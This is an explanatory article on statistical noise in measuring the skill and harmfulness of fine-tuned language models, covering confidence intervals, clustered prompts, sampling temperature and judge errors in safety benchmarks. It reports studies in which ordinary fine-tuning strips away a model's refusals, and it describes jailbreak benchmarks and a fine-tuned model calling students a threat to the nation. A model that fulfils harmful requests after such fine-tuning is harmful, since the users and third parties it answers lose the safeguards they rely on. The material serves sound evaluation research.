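# Noise in skill–safety comparisons of fine-tuned language models: training seeds, small test sets and confidence intervals

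## What a skill–safety frontier is and where its numbers come from

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model (the base model) on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. The developer collects questions from the domain of interest together with good answers, and a training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers come closer to the examples. The aim is to make the model more skilled in that domain, for instance at answering medical exam questions. A frequent side effect is that the model refuses fewer harmful requests.

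People who propose fine-tuning methods therefore plot each trained model as a point, with its skill on the horizontal axis and its harmfulness on the vertical axis. The points that no other point beats on both axes form the skill–safety frontier. Training costs money, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers usually run such experiments only once, with one fixed set of parameters. The points would move if somebody repeated the work, and a reader of the plot needs to know whether they would move by more than the gaps between the methods.

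### Why harmless training data can lower safety

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write fine-tuning as the search for a weight change $\Delta\theta$ that solves

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights of the original model, $u_i$ the $i$-th training question, $a_i$ the wanted answer, $s_i$ the standing instructions that precede the question, and $p$ the probability of $a_i$ under the changed weights. The original developer has usually trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but the sum has no term for refusals, so the objective does not penalize a weight change that improves the example answers and weakens refusals.

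Qi and colleagues tried this with Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, the share of harmful prompts that the model fulfilled rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly raised the share somewhat less for both models.

The effect also appears in newer models. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two newer open models on the same two datasets, five times for each combination of model and dataset, and harmfulness rose in every combination. When they fine-tuned one of the models on its own answers to the training questions, harmfulness ended only slightly above its starting level. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from training on answers that are new to the model, and little from the fine-tuning process itself. The harmfulness of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini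 fell instead, probably because OpenAI's fine-tuning service includes its own safeguards.

The internal cause of this loss of safety is less settled. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, argue that a fine-tuned model still represents a request as harmful and loses only the link from that representation to a refusal. After they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training, it fulfilled 0% of their harmful prompts. Fine-tuning it on a hundred harmless Alpaca examples raised the rate to 85.7%, and ten safety examples brought it back to 0%. Ten examples are probably too few to reteach the notion of harm, so the model presumably still had it. However, the same hundred Alpaca examples also cut the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 66.5% to 52.5%, so they may have damaged more than the link to refusal. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026)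 offers a rival explanation, in which the training steps start out at right angles to the weight directions that matter for safety and then drift into them. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several more, including that safety training mostly shapes the first few words of an answer.

The studies also disagree about which harmless data are dangerous. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) reports that training on 100 selected examples, often lists, bullet points or math questions, led a model to comply with over 70% of harmful requests, against under 20% after training on random examples. Guo and colleagues found 63% to 83% compliance after training on 100 random examples. Different base models and training settings may explain the gap. Qi and colleagues had already found that larger learning rates (bigger steps in weight space) and smaller batches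 generally raise harmfulness.

### How one point comes about

A point on the plot takes five steps.

1. Fine-tune the base model with the chosen method and settings. The result is a checkpoint, one saved set of weights.
2. Put the domain test questions to the checkpoint and collect its answers.
3. Put the safety prompt set, a fixed list of harmful prompts, to the same checkpoint.
4. Have a judge, which may be a person but is usually another model, label each answer to a harmful prompt as harmful or not.
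5. Take two averages.

The first average is the skill score, the share of domain test questions that the model answers correctly. The second is the harmfulness rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model fulfils instead of refusing, so lower is safer. With $n$ prompts,

$$\hat h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} y_j$$

where $y_j$ is 1 if the judge labels the answer to prompt $j$ as harmful and 0 otherwise. The hat marks an estimate. Guo and colleagues use the same formula under the name "attack success rate", which is common in this literature.

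Steps 3 and 4 vary between studies. Fraser and colleagues used 440 prompts, ten for each of 44 kinds of harm, and their judge was a small language model trained on 2,640 hand-labelled answers to tell fulfilment from refusal. Qi and colleagues used 330 prompts, 30 for each of 11 forbidden uses, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counts towards their harmfulness rate, so an answer scored 4 counts as harmless, though Fraser and colleagues' judge might well count it as fulfilment. The two papers' rates therefore measure different things, even if both are 10%. The skill axis has the same problem. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), for example, reports general knowledge and reasoning tests alongside scores on the fine-tuning tasks.

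### Several points from one method

One method can supply several points on the frontier because most methods have an adjustable setting, usually the amount of safety data (harmful prompts paired with safe responses) mixed into training. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained six variants with 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of about 100,000 safety examples, and held the other training data at about 900,000 examples. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets the weight of the safety data to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Up to 0.5, the models became safer with no real loss of medical skill. Beyond 0.5, safety kept improving but medical scores fell. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in two 7-billion-parameter models, with no meaningful further gain in immediate safety at the highest shares of safety data.

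The points do not always line up so neatly. When Qi and colleagues mixed 0, 250, 500 and 1,000 safety examples into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 31.8%, 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%. The final rise amounts to eight prompts out of 330, and these four rates alone cannot show whether it is a real reversal. Real reversals may exist. *DataRx* (2026) describes one source of safety data that made models less safe as its share of the training mix grew, and another that helped in small amounts but sometimes hurt in larger ones, perhaps because its examples covered too few kinds of risk. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) found that too many safety examples also make models overly cautious, which the harmfulness rate does not measure.

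To compare points, one needs a rule for when one is better than another. Point $P$ dominates point $Q$ if it is at least as good on both axes and better on one. With $s$ for skill and $h$ for harmfulness,

$$s_P \ge s_Q \quad\text{and}\quad h_P \le h_Q, \quad\text{with at least one of the two strict.}$$

The frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, consists of the points that no other point dominates. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) states the same rule for any settings a developer can choose and any number of objectives, and adds that developers can discard every dominated setting without loss. This is correct for the true rates, but a plot shows estimates, and a setting may look dominated only because its one measurement came out worse by chance.

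### An invented example

Suppose a team wants to compare two fine-tuning methods, A and B, on the same base model. For each method, it trains one model at each of three settings, from little safety data (setting 1) to a lot (setting 3). Every model answers the same 1,000 exam questions and 300 harmful prompts, once each, and one judge labels the answers to the harmful prompts. These numbers are made up and stay the same from here on.

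| Model | Skill score | Correct answers out of 1,000 | Harmfulness rate | Harmful answers out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 74.0% | 740 | 19.0% | 57 |
| A1 | 73.0% | 730 | 14.0% | 42 |
| B2 | 72.5% | 725 | 13.0% | 39 |
| A2 | 71.0% | 710 | 8.0% | 24 |
| B3 | 69.5% | 695 | 7.0% | 21 |
| A3 | 68.0% | 680 | 4.0% | 12 |

The rows are ordered from the most skilled model to the least, and the harmfulness rate falls with each row. In any two rows, the upper model is more skilled and the lower one is safer, so neither dominates the other on the plot. All six points therefore lie on the pooled frontier, the frontier of both methods' points taken together, and the two methods alternate along it.

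A few different results would change which models are on the frontier. A1 and B2 differ by five exam questions and three harmful prompts. If the judge had labelled three fewer of A1's answers as harmful, A1 would have matched B2's 13.0% harmful-answer rate with a higher skill score, and B2 would have dropped off the frontier. If B2 had got five more exam questions right, A1 would have dropped off instead. A2 and B3 differ by 15 exam questions but also by only three harmful prompts, so three fewer harmful answers from A2 would push B3 off the frontier.

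No two models have the same skill score, so the table allows no direct comparison of the two methods' harmfulness rates at matched skill. But all six models answered the same prompts, so one can compare any two of them prompt by prompt, which statisticians call a paired comparison.

### Where chance enters

Chance gets into the six points in five places.

- The 300 prompts are one possible selection among many, and if one thinks of them, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, does, as a random draw from a much larger imagined set, another draw would give another rate.
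- A model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same checkpoint can refuse a prompt on one try and fulfil it on the next, which Fraser and colleagues caught a fine-tuned Llama model doing.
- The judge mislabels some answers, in either direction.
- Every training run depends on its training seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the data and, as *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes, the starting values of the adapter (the small block of extra weights that many methods train), and the spread in scores when only this seed changes is the run-to-run variance.
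- Researchers often try many settings and keep the best, as in the sweep of 108 training configurations in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), and the setting that comes out best has probably had some luck.

Exam questions with an answer key need no judge. Otherwise the list applies to the skill score too.

### What a plot can be evidence for

Researchers show uncertainty with error bars, usually based on the standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. They use it to calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Both depend on what "the true value" means, and readers of a skill–safety plot mean at least three different things by it.

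A simple sum helps to keep them apart. Write a measured harmfulness rate as

$$\hat h = \mu + b + r + e$$

where $\mu$ is the method's average harmfulness rate over many base models and many training runs, $b$ is the shift due to this particular base model, $r$ the shift due to this particular training run, and $e$ the error from the choice of prompts, the random answers and the judge.

Someone choosing which of the six checkpoints to deploy cares about $\mu + b + r$, the true rate of each exact model, so only $e$ is error. The claim "A2 is safer than B2" is about these particular models. The team's 300 prompts provide most of the information needed to put an error bar on this claim, but the judge's mistakes need a separate check.

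Someone who trains their own model with the same method and base model will get a different $r$. The true value is now $\mu + b$, and the error bar has to cover $r$ as well as $e$. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) explained in *The MultiBERTs*, for an earlier generation of language models, that conclusions from an experiment on one checkpoint apply to that checkpoint and need not hold for the procedure that produced it. They released 25 separately trained copies of one model so that others could study the procedure. *Projected Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about fine-tuned checkpoints, adding that repeated sampling from one checkpoint can establish that checkpoint's score but gives no information about where another training run would land. The invented example cannot supply this error bar, because estimating a variance from $R$ runs requires dividing by $R-1$, which is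 zero with one run per setting. The gaps between settings 1, 2 and 3 are no substitute, because the team changed the safety data on purpose.

The broadest claim is that A beats B in general, including on base models the study didn't test. The true value is then $\mu$, and $b$ becomes error too. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used 25 pretraining datasets, three base models per dataset and two safety-training runs per base model, for a total of 150 small models. They measured how often jailbreaks (prompts that wrap a harmful request in a trick) succeeded on each model. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance, the particular base model within a dataset for 32%, and the safety-training seed for 19%. The intervals around these shares are wide, and the study used general safety training with no domain fine-tuning.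 Still, the seed had the smallest share, and it is the only one of the three factors that a team can vary while staying on one base model.

Comparing methods A and B requires knowing how much the gap between them varies across base models, and it can vary a lot. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and finds that medical fine-tuning consistently improved safety in the UltraMedical family and lowered it in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe. The developers presumably also used different training recipes, so the base model may not be the only cause. But a team that had studied only one of these families would have had no evidence about the others, however many prompts and training seeds it had used. An error bar for a general claim about A and B has to come from several base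 models, with both methods run on each.

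## How much a few hundred harmful prompts can show

In the invented example, model A2 gave harmful answers to 24 of 300 prompts, a harmfulness rate of 8.0%. The uncertainty in that rate depends on whether it is meant to describe only these 300 prompts or the larger set of harmful requests they represent.

### The fixed list and the larger set

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US standards institute NIST, have a name for each of the two targets. Benchmark accuracy is the score on one fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is the score on the broader population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to harmfulness rates, and a formula from Miller makes it precise. With one answer per prompt, the variance of a measured rate is

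$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat h)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}$$

Here $x$ is the chance that the model fulfils a given prompt, and $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ is the variance of that chance across the prompts in the larger set. The second term, $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$, is the average variance from the model answering the same prompt differently on different tries.

Someone who cares only about the fixed list can drop $\operatorname{Var}(x)$, because the prompts are no longer chosen at random. The only remaining noise comes from randomness in the answers and mistakes by the judge. If A2 and B3 each always gave the same answer to a given prompt and the judge made no mistakes, A2's 8.0% and B3's 7.0% would mean a certain difference of three prompts on this list. That reading makes sense for, say, a company with a list of requests that its chatbot must never fulfil, but much less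 for a comparison of training methods, where nobody cares about those three prompts in particular.

In practice, however, people write harmful prompts, copy them from older collections or have a language model generate them, rather than drawing them at random from a larger set. An error bar therefore covers only the prompts that the same procedure could have produced. A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) doubted that such a collection could ever be called representative, because what it should represent keeps changing.

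Rewording the prompts can change a result more than sampling error does. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains 440 harmful instructions, each reworded in 20 ways. GPT-4o fulfilled 30% of the originals, 32% of the French translations and 90% of the versions that framed the request as a logical appeal. A confidence interval calculated from the 440 originals would not have included 90%.

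### The standard error of a rate

Suppose that the prompts are independent draws from the larger set and that the model gives a harmful answer to a random one with probability $p$. The label $y$ is then 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and its mean is $p$. Its variance is the average squared distance from that mean:

$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$$

The variances of independent labels add up, so the sum of $n$ labels has variance $np(1-p)$. The rate is that sum divided by $n$, which divides the variance by $n^2$. The square root of the result is the standard error:

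$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Since $p$ is unknown, the standard error is usually calculated from the measured rate instead. For A2 this gives $\sqrt{0.08\times0.92/300}=0.0157$, or about 1.6 percentage points. With many prompts, the measured rate approximately follows a bell curve around the true rate, by the central limit theorem, so it falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time. The simple 95% confidence interval is therefore the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which for A2 is 8.0% ± 3.1 points, or 4.9% to 11.1%.

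The part after the ± sign is the half-width. In percentage points, it comes to:

| Prompts | Rate 5% | Rate 10% | Rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| 300 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| 440 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

Higher rates have wider intervals in percentage points but narrower ones relative to the rate. With 100 prompts and a rate of 5%, the half-width is nearly as large as the rate. The width shrinks with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. The smallest change that a study can reliably detect shrinks in the same way. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured compliance with 35 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. The smallest shift the study could reliably detect was 11 to 23 points, depending on the models.

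The formula also works for the skill score. A2 answered 71.0% of 1,000 exam questions correctly, so its score has a half-width of 2.8 points. This interval is only slightly narrower than the one for safety, even though the exam has more than three times as many questions as the safety set has prompts, because $p(1-p)$ is 0.21 at a rate of 71% and only 0.07 at 8%. Neighbouring models in the example differ in skill by at most 1.5 points, which is less than this half-width.

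### Rates near zero

Safety training aims for low harmfulness rates, and the simple interval is unreliable at low rates because its standard error is calculated from the measured rate. A study that happens to see few harmful answers gets both a low estimate and a small standard error, so the interval is narrowest when it should extend furthest upwards. One harmful answer in 300 gives 0.3% ± 0.7 points, which includes impossible negative rates. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the lower end falls below zero whenever the rate is above zero but under $1/(1+n/1.96^2)$. For 300 prompts, that means one to three harmful answers. With no harmful answers, the interval is a single point at zero.

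If a model's true rate of harmful answers is 1%, about 5% of studies with 300 prompts would find no harmful answer, and about 15% would find exactly one. In both cases the upper end of the simple 95% interval is below 1%, so the interval misses the true rate in at least a fifth of such studies. Bowyer and colleagues found a smaller shortfall in simulations with 100 questions, where 92.5% of the intervals contained the true rate. However, they drew the true rates evenly from 0 to 100%, so most were far from zero.

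The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids the problem. It collects every candidate rate $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, and it calculates the standard error at the candidate rate instead of the measured one:

$$|\hat h-p|\le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in $p$, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

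$$\frac{\hat h+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat h(1-\hat h)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

A2 gave 24 harmful answers out of 300, so $z^2/n$ is 0.0128. The numerator is 0.0864 ± 0.0314, and dividing by 1.0128 gives an interval of 5.4% to 11.6%. B2 gave 39 harmful answers out of 300, so the numerator is 0.1364 ± 0.0386 and the interval is 9.7% to 17.3%. The six models compare as follows.

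| Model | Harmful answers out of 300 | Harmfulness rate | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 57 | 19.0% | 15.0–23.8% |
| A1 | 42 | 14.0% | 10.5–18.4% |
| B2 | 39 | 13.0% | 9.7–17.3% |
| A2 | 24 | 8.0% | 5.4–11.6% |
| B3 | 21 | 7.0% | 4.6–10.5% |
| A3 | 12 | 4.0% | 2.3–6.9% |

Every interval overlaps with the one below it. That does not settle whether two models differ, because a paired comparison may still separate them.

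With 300 prompts and an observed rate of 8%, the Wilson interval is only about half a percentage point higher than the simple one, so the choice hardly matters for most of the table. Miller recommends the simple formula, which works well enough for a long exam with middling scores. Bowyer and colleagues reply that it is hard to tell in advance whether a test is long enough, and that the better methods are no harder to apply. They seem to have the stronger case for harmfulness rates. With a true rate of 1% and 300 prompts, the Wilson interval contains the true rate in about 97% of studies, against 80% for the simple one. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian alternative, which starts by treating all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely and then updates on the data. After $k$ harmful answers in $n$, the result is a Beta distribution with parameters $1+k$ and $1+n-k$, and its middle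 95% is the interval. The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called "exact", tends to be wider than necessary.

For a score of 0 out of 300, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to $z^2/(n+z^2)$, which is 1.3%. A simpler upper bound comes from the chance of 300 harmless answers in a row, which is $(1-p)^{300}$ if the true rate is $p$. Setting this to 5% gives $p=1-0.05^{1/300}$, or 0.99%. At any higher rate, more than 95% of studies this size would contain at least one harmful answer. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to $3/n$ for large $n$, and statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives 3% for 100 harmless answers, 1% for 300, 0.7% for 440 and 0.3% for 1,000. The Wilson bound of 1.3% is higher because a two-sided interval allows 2.5% error at each end, while the rule of three allows the full 5% at the upper end.

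Even a correct upper bound holds only for prompts like those in the set. Xie and colleagues collected published scores for the same models on several safety benchmarks. Meta's Llama-2-70b-chat scored 0% on StrongREJECT, which has 346 prompts by their count, and 12.3% on SORRY-Bench. For 346 prompts with no harmful answers, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.9%. The benchmarks use different judges, which may account for part of the gap, but the requests in their prompts also differ.

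### Prompts that resemble one another

All the formulas so far assume that the prompts are independent, meaning that the model's answer to one gives no hint about its answers to the others. This is rarely true of real safety prompt sets. Some prompts share a harm category or a template ("Write a tutorial on how to ..."), and some are the same request reworded. A model that refuses one prompt in such a group, called a cluster, will probably refuse the others. Clustered prompts therefore provide less information than the same number of independent prompts.

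The correction that Miller proposes adds a term for every pair of prompts in the same cluster:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}(y_{i,c}-\hat h)(y_{j,c}-\hat h)}$$

where $y_{i,c}$ is the label of the $i$-th prompt in cluster $c$. The product is positive when both answers lie on the same side of the average, and negative when they lie on opposite sides. If answers within a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error is left. If they always agree, each cluster counts as a single observation. For clusters of equal size $m$, the formula simplifies to

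$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\mathrm{SE}\times\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

with $\rho$ for the correlation between two answers from the same cluster. A small $\rho$ can do a lot of damage when clusters are large. With ten prompts per cluster and a correlation of 0.1, the interval is already 1.4 times as wide.

Miller measured the effect on three skill benchmarks with Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The ordinary standard error there was 0.44 points and the clustered one 1.34, about three times as large. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, the 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The clustered error was 1.88 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, and 1.10 times on RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions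 per passage.

Fraser and colleagues used the 440 original SORRY-Bench prompts, ten in each of 44 harm categories, so their clusters are the same size as MGSM's. If answers within a category were as correlated as answers within an MGSM cluster, the half-width of the confidence interval at a 10% rate would be 5.3 points instead of 2.8. That may be too pessimistic, since ten translations of one maths question are more alike than ten prompts about fraud. But compliance clearly varies by category. Across the 56 models that Xie and colleagues tested, the average model fulfilled 9% to 11% of requests about harassment, sexual crimes or crimes involving children, while most models readily gave legal advice. GPT-4o refused all ten requests for sexually explicit content, and Gemini-1.5-Flash refused all 50 prompts in the five categories of unqualified advice.

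Whether to apply the correction depends on what the rate is meant to describe. In an extreme case, a model that fulfils all ten prompts in 4 of the 44 categories and refuses everything else has a harmfulness rate of 40 out of 440, or 9.1%.

- The ordinary formula gives a half-width of 2.7 points.
- The clustered formula gives 8.5 points, because the model in effect took 44 tests, not 440. This suits a claim about harm in general, including kinds of harm that the 44 categories leave out, since another list of categories might have contained two of the model's weak spots, or eight.
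- For a claim about new prompts from the same 44 categories, the half-width is close to zero. Ten fresh prompts per category would very likely give about 9.1% again.

The third figure follows from the design of the test set. When a set always covers the same categories with the same number of prompts, differences between categories add no random variation to the rate. The ordinary formula then gives an interval that is too wide, and the clustered formula gives one that is much too wide. Papers that propose a fine-tuning method usually claim that it is safer in general, so they need the clustered formula.

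The clustered formula is unreliable when there are few clusters. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with up to 100 questions, both the ordinary and the clustered intervals contained the true value less often than they should have. Only a Bayesian model, in which each cluster has its own rate drawn from a common distribution, gave intervals that contained it often enough. Qi and colleagues' 330 prompts cover just 11 forbidden uses, and so form only 11 clusters. The formula also fails when no prompt leads to a harmful answer, because the clustered standard error is then zero, like the ordinary one. The rule of three still works if applied to clusters. If a model either fails or passes each of 44 categories entirely, zero harmful answers to 440 prompts rules out only failure rates above 3/44, or 7% of categories.

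### The prompt sets in use

Fine-tuning studies mostly take their harmful prompts from published sets. Except for SORRY-Bench and AdvBench, the sizes below come from Xie and colleagues' survey of earlier benchmarks. The survey rounds AdvBench to 500 prompts, so its size here is the 520 given in *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026). The last column is calculated as if the prompts were independent, so it gives the best case for a claim about harm in general.

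| Set | Harmful prompts | Make-up | Half-width at a 10% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-Not-Answer | 939 | 12 types of harm; GPT-4 wrote them, people edited them | 1.9 |
| AdvBench | 520 | no categories; an uncensored language model wrote them | 2.6 |
| HarmBench | 510 | 7 broad categories, some prompts multimodal; people wrote them | 2.6 |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | 44 categories of 10; partly from older sets | 2.8 |
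| StrongREJECT | 346 | 6 categories; people, older sets and a language model | 3.2 |
| HEx-PHI (Qi and colleagues' set) | 330 | 11 forbidden uses of 30 | 3.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe part | 200 | people wrote them to accompany 250 safe prompts that sound unsafe | 4.2 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 100 | 10 categories; half new, half from older sets | 5.9 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 100 | 10 categories; a jailbroken ChatGPT wrote them | 5.9 |

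A paper that names a test set may not have used all of it. *Similar Models Learn Differently* started with 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, another common source, and found that 196 of them also occurred in the safety training data, 185 word for word. The study was right to drop these prompts, because a model may refuse a prompt it saw in training but fulfil a similar one it didn't see. Only 2 prompts from AdvBench and 3 from XSTest overlapped with the training data.

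Attack success rates also vary by category within the other sets. *HarmBench* (2024) reports that attacks succeeded much less often on its copyright prompts than elsewhere, and considerably more often on prompts that came with specific context. Two studies that use different subsets of HarmBench can therefore get different rates for the same model.

### What near-duplicates add

AdvBench has 520 prompts, but many repeat the same request in different words. When *HarmBench* removed duplicates by meaning, partly by hand, it found 58 unique behaviours in AdvBench. With 58 independent observations, the half-width at a 10% rate would be 7.7 points, against 2.6 for 520. The actual half-width lies between these values, depending on how much the wording affects the answer. One practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* found that many AdvBench prompts differ only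 superficially, and another made the same complaint about BeaverTails.

Rewordings do add something. Suppose a set has $G$ distinct requests in $m$ wordings each, and again write $\rho$ for the correlation between answers to two wordings of the same request. Then

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{p(1-p)}{G}\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

Adding more wordings of each request shrinks the second term in the brackets, which is the variation from phrasing and random answers, but leaves the first term unchanged. With 100 requests, a rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, one wording each gives a half-width of 5.9 points. Ten wordings each, or 1,000 prompts in all, reduce it to 4.4, and more wordings cannot bring it below 4.2. A thousand unrelated requests would give 1.9. The 8,800 reworded prompts that Xie and colleagues made come from only 440 requests in 44 categories. They are valuable for measuring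 how much wording matters, but they make the estimate of the overall rate only a little more precise.

Kaplan takes this into account. For two other tests, one of self-interest and one of acceptance of human oversight, he wrote 30 questions each and had a language model phrase each question in six ways, giving 180 prompts per test. He calculated his intervals by resampling whole questions with all their wordings, so each test had 30 independent units rather than 180.

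Near-duplicates can even make an estimate worse if they are unevenly spread. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, compared the text of its 200 harm prompts and found 38 redundant. All 38 came from one source, whose 66 prompts fell into 28 groups, the largest with 12 members. It concludes that the set contains 162 effectively unique prompts and that an interval based on 200 is too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{200/162}=1.11$.

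That factor is probably too small if near-duplicates get the same answer. The group of 12 then has twelve times the weight of a single prompt, so one refusal or fulfilment moves the rate by six points. With perfect agreement inside each group, the clustered formula gives an effective number of prompts of $n^2/\sum m_g^2$, where $m_g$ is the size of group $g$. For the group sizes that *FUSE* lists, this is $40{,}000/486$, or about 82 prompts, and an interval that treats all 200 prompts as independent is too narrow by a factor of 1.56. Keeping one prompt from each group and dropping the other 38 would then give a more precise rate than keeping all 200.

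## Random answers and judge errors

The intervals so far account for the choice of prompts, but not for the randomness of the model's answers or the judge's mistakes. Collecting more answers reduces the noise from the model, but it doesn't remove the bias of a judge that errs consistently in one direction.

### Sampling temperature

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score $z_i$ for every possible next token. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

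$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the sampling temperature. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, and a low one concentrates them on the highest-scoring tokens. At $T=0$ the formula no longer applies, and the software takes the top-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding.

Suppose a model can begin its answer to a harmful prompt with "Sorry" or "Sure", and "Sorry" scores 2 points higher. The model then begins with "Sure" in 12% of tries at a temperature of 1, in 5% at 0.7, in 0.1% at 0.3 and never at 0. The rest of the answer usually follows from the opening, so one random draw can decide between a refusal and a harmful answer. For example, Fraser and colleagues asked a fine-tuned Llama model, at a temperature of 0.7, for the meanest possible remark about Chinese and Asian students. In one answer the model told the user to be ashamed, and in another it called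 the students a threat to the nation.

### How often the label changes

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how common this is. The study first appeared in December 2025, and the figures here come from its October 2026 revision. Larsen tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench. Each model answered each prompt in 20 sampling configurations, with five random seeds at each of the temperatures 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled all 70,080 answers as refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

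The 20 labels were not all the same for 18% of prompts with Gemma 3 12B, and for 26% to 28% with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B. These percentages overstate how much random answers affect a harmfulness rate. If a model fulfils a prompt on 5% of tries, there is a 64% chance that it will do so at least once in 20 tries, so the prompt will probably count as unstable even though nearly every answer is a refusal. Some changes are also only between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of unstable prompts across the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

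The instability was also concentrated in certain topics. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and called a prompt highly unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. By this definition, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were highly unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. A safety prompt set with many copyright requests will therefore give noisier rates than one without them.

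Larsen also measured how often a single answer gets the same label as most answers to the same prompt. This analysis used only Llama 3.1 8B, with a larger Llama model as the judge.

| Temperature | Prompts with changing labels, five answers each (range over four models) | One answer matches the majority | Majority of three matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9–12.0% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 9.9–17.6% | 95.1% | 97.4% |
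| 0.7 | 11.3–20.1% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 12.6–23.6% | 90.3% | 94.8% |

To reach 97% agreement with the majority answer, Larsen recommends one answer per prompt at a temperature of 0, three at low temperatures up to 0.3 and more than three at 0.7 and above. An evaluator who pools answers from all four temperatures needs ten, because a single answer then matches the majority only 92.5% of the time. These numbers are probably a little optimistic, because Larsen drew the smaller samples from the same five answers (20 in the pooled case) that determined the majority. All five together therefore match the majority by construction, whereas an independent set of answers would match it less often.

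Labels changed even at a temperature of 0, where the model should always write the same answer. When a graphics processor handles many prompts at once, the order of its additions can vary, which can change how the results are rounded. If two tokens have nearly the same score, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers to 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 17.6%. The judge also gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 prompts for which Qwen's five answers were identical, perhaps because Larsen ran it at its default temperature of 1.0. The 5–12% at a temperature of 0 therefore reflects both unstable answers and unstable judging.

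### What repeated answers do to the error bar

The most direct way to see this noise is to test one checkpoint several times. Fraser and colleagues tested their base models and one fine-tuned version of each five times at a temperature of 0.7. The harmfulness rate generally varied more for the fine-tuned models. The team concluded that a lucky or unlucky test could change how a researcher interprets the result.

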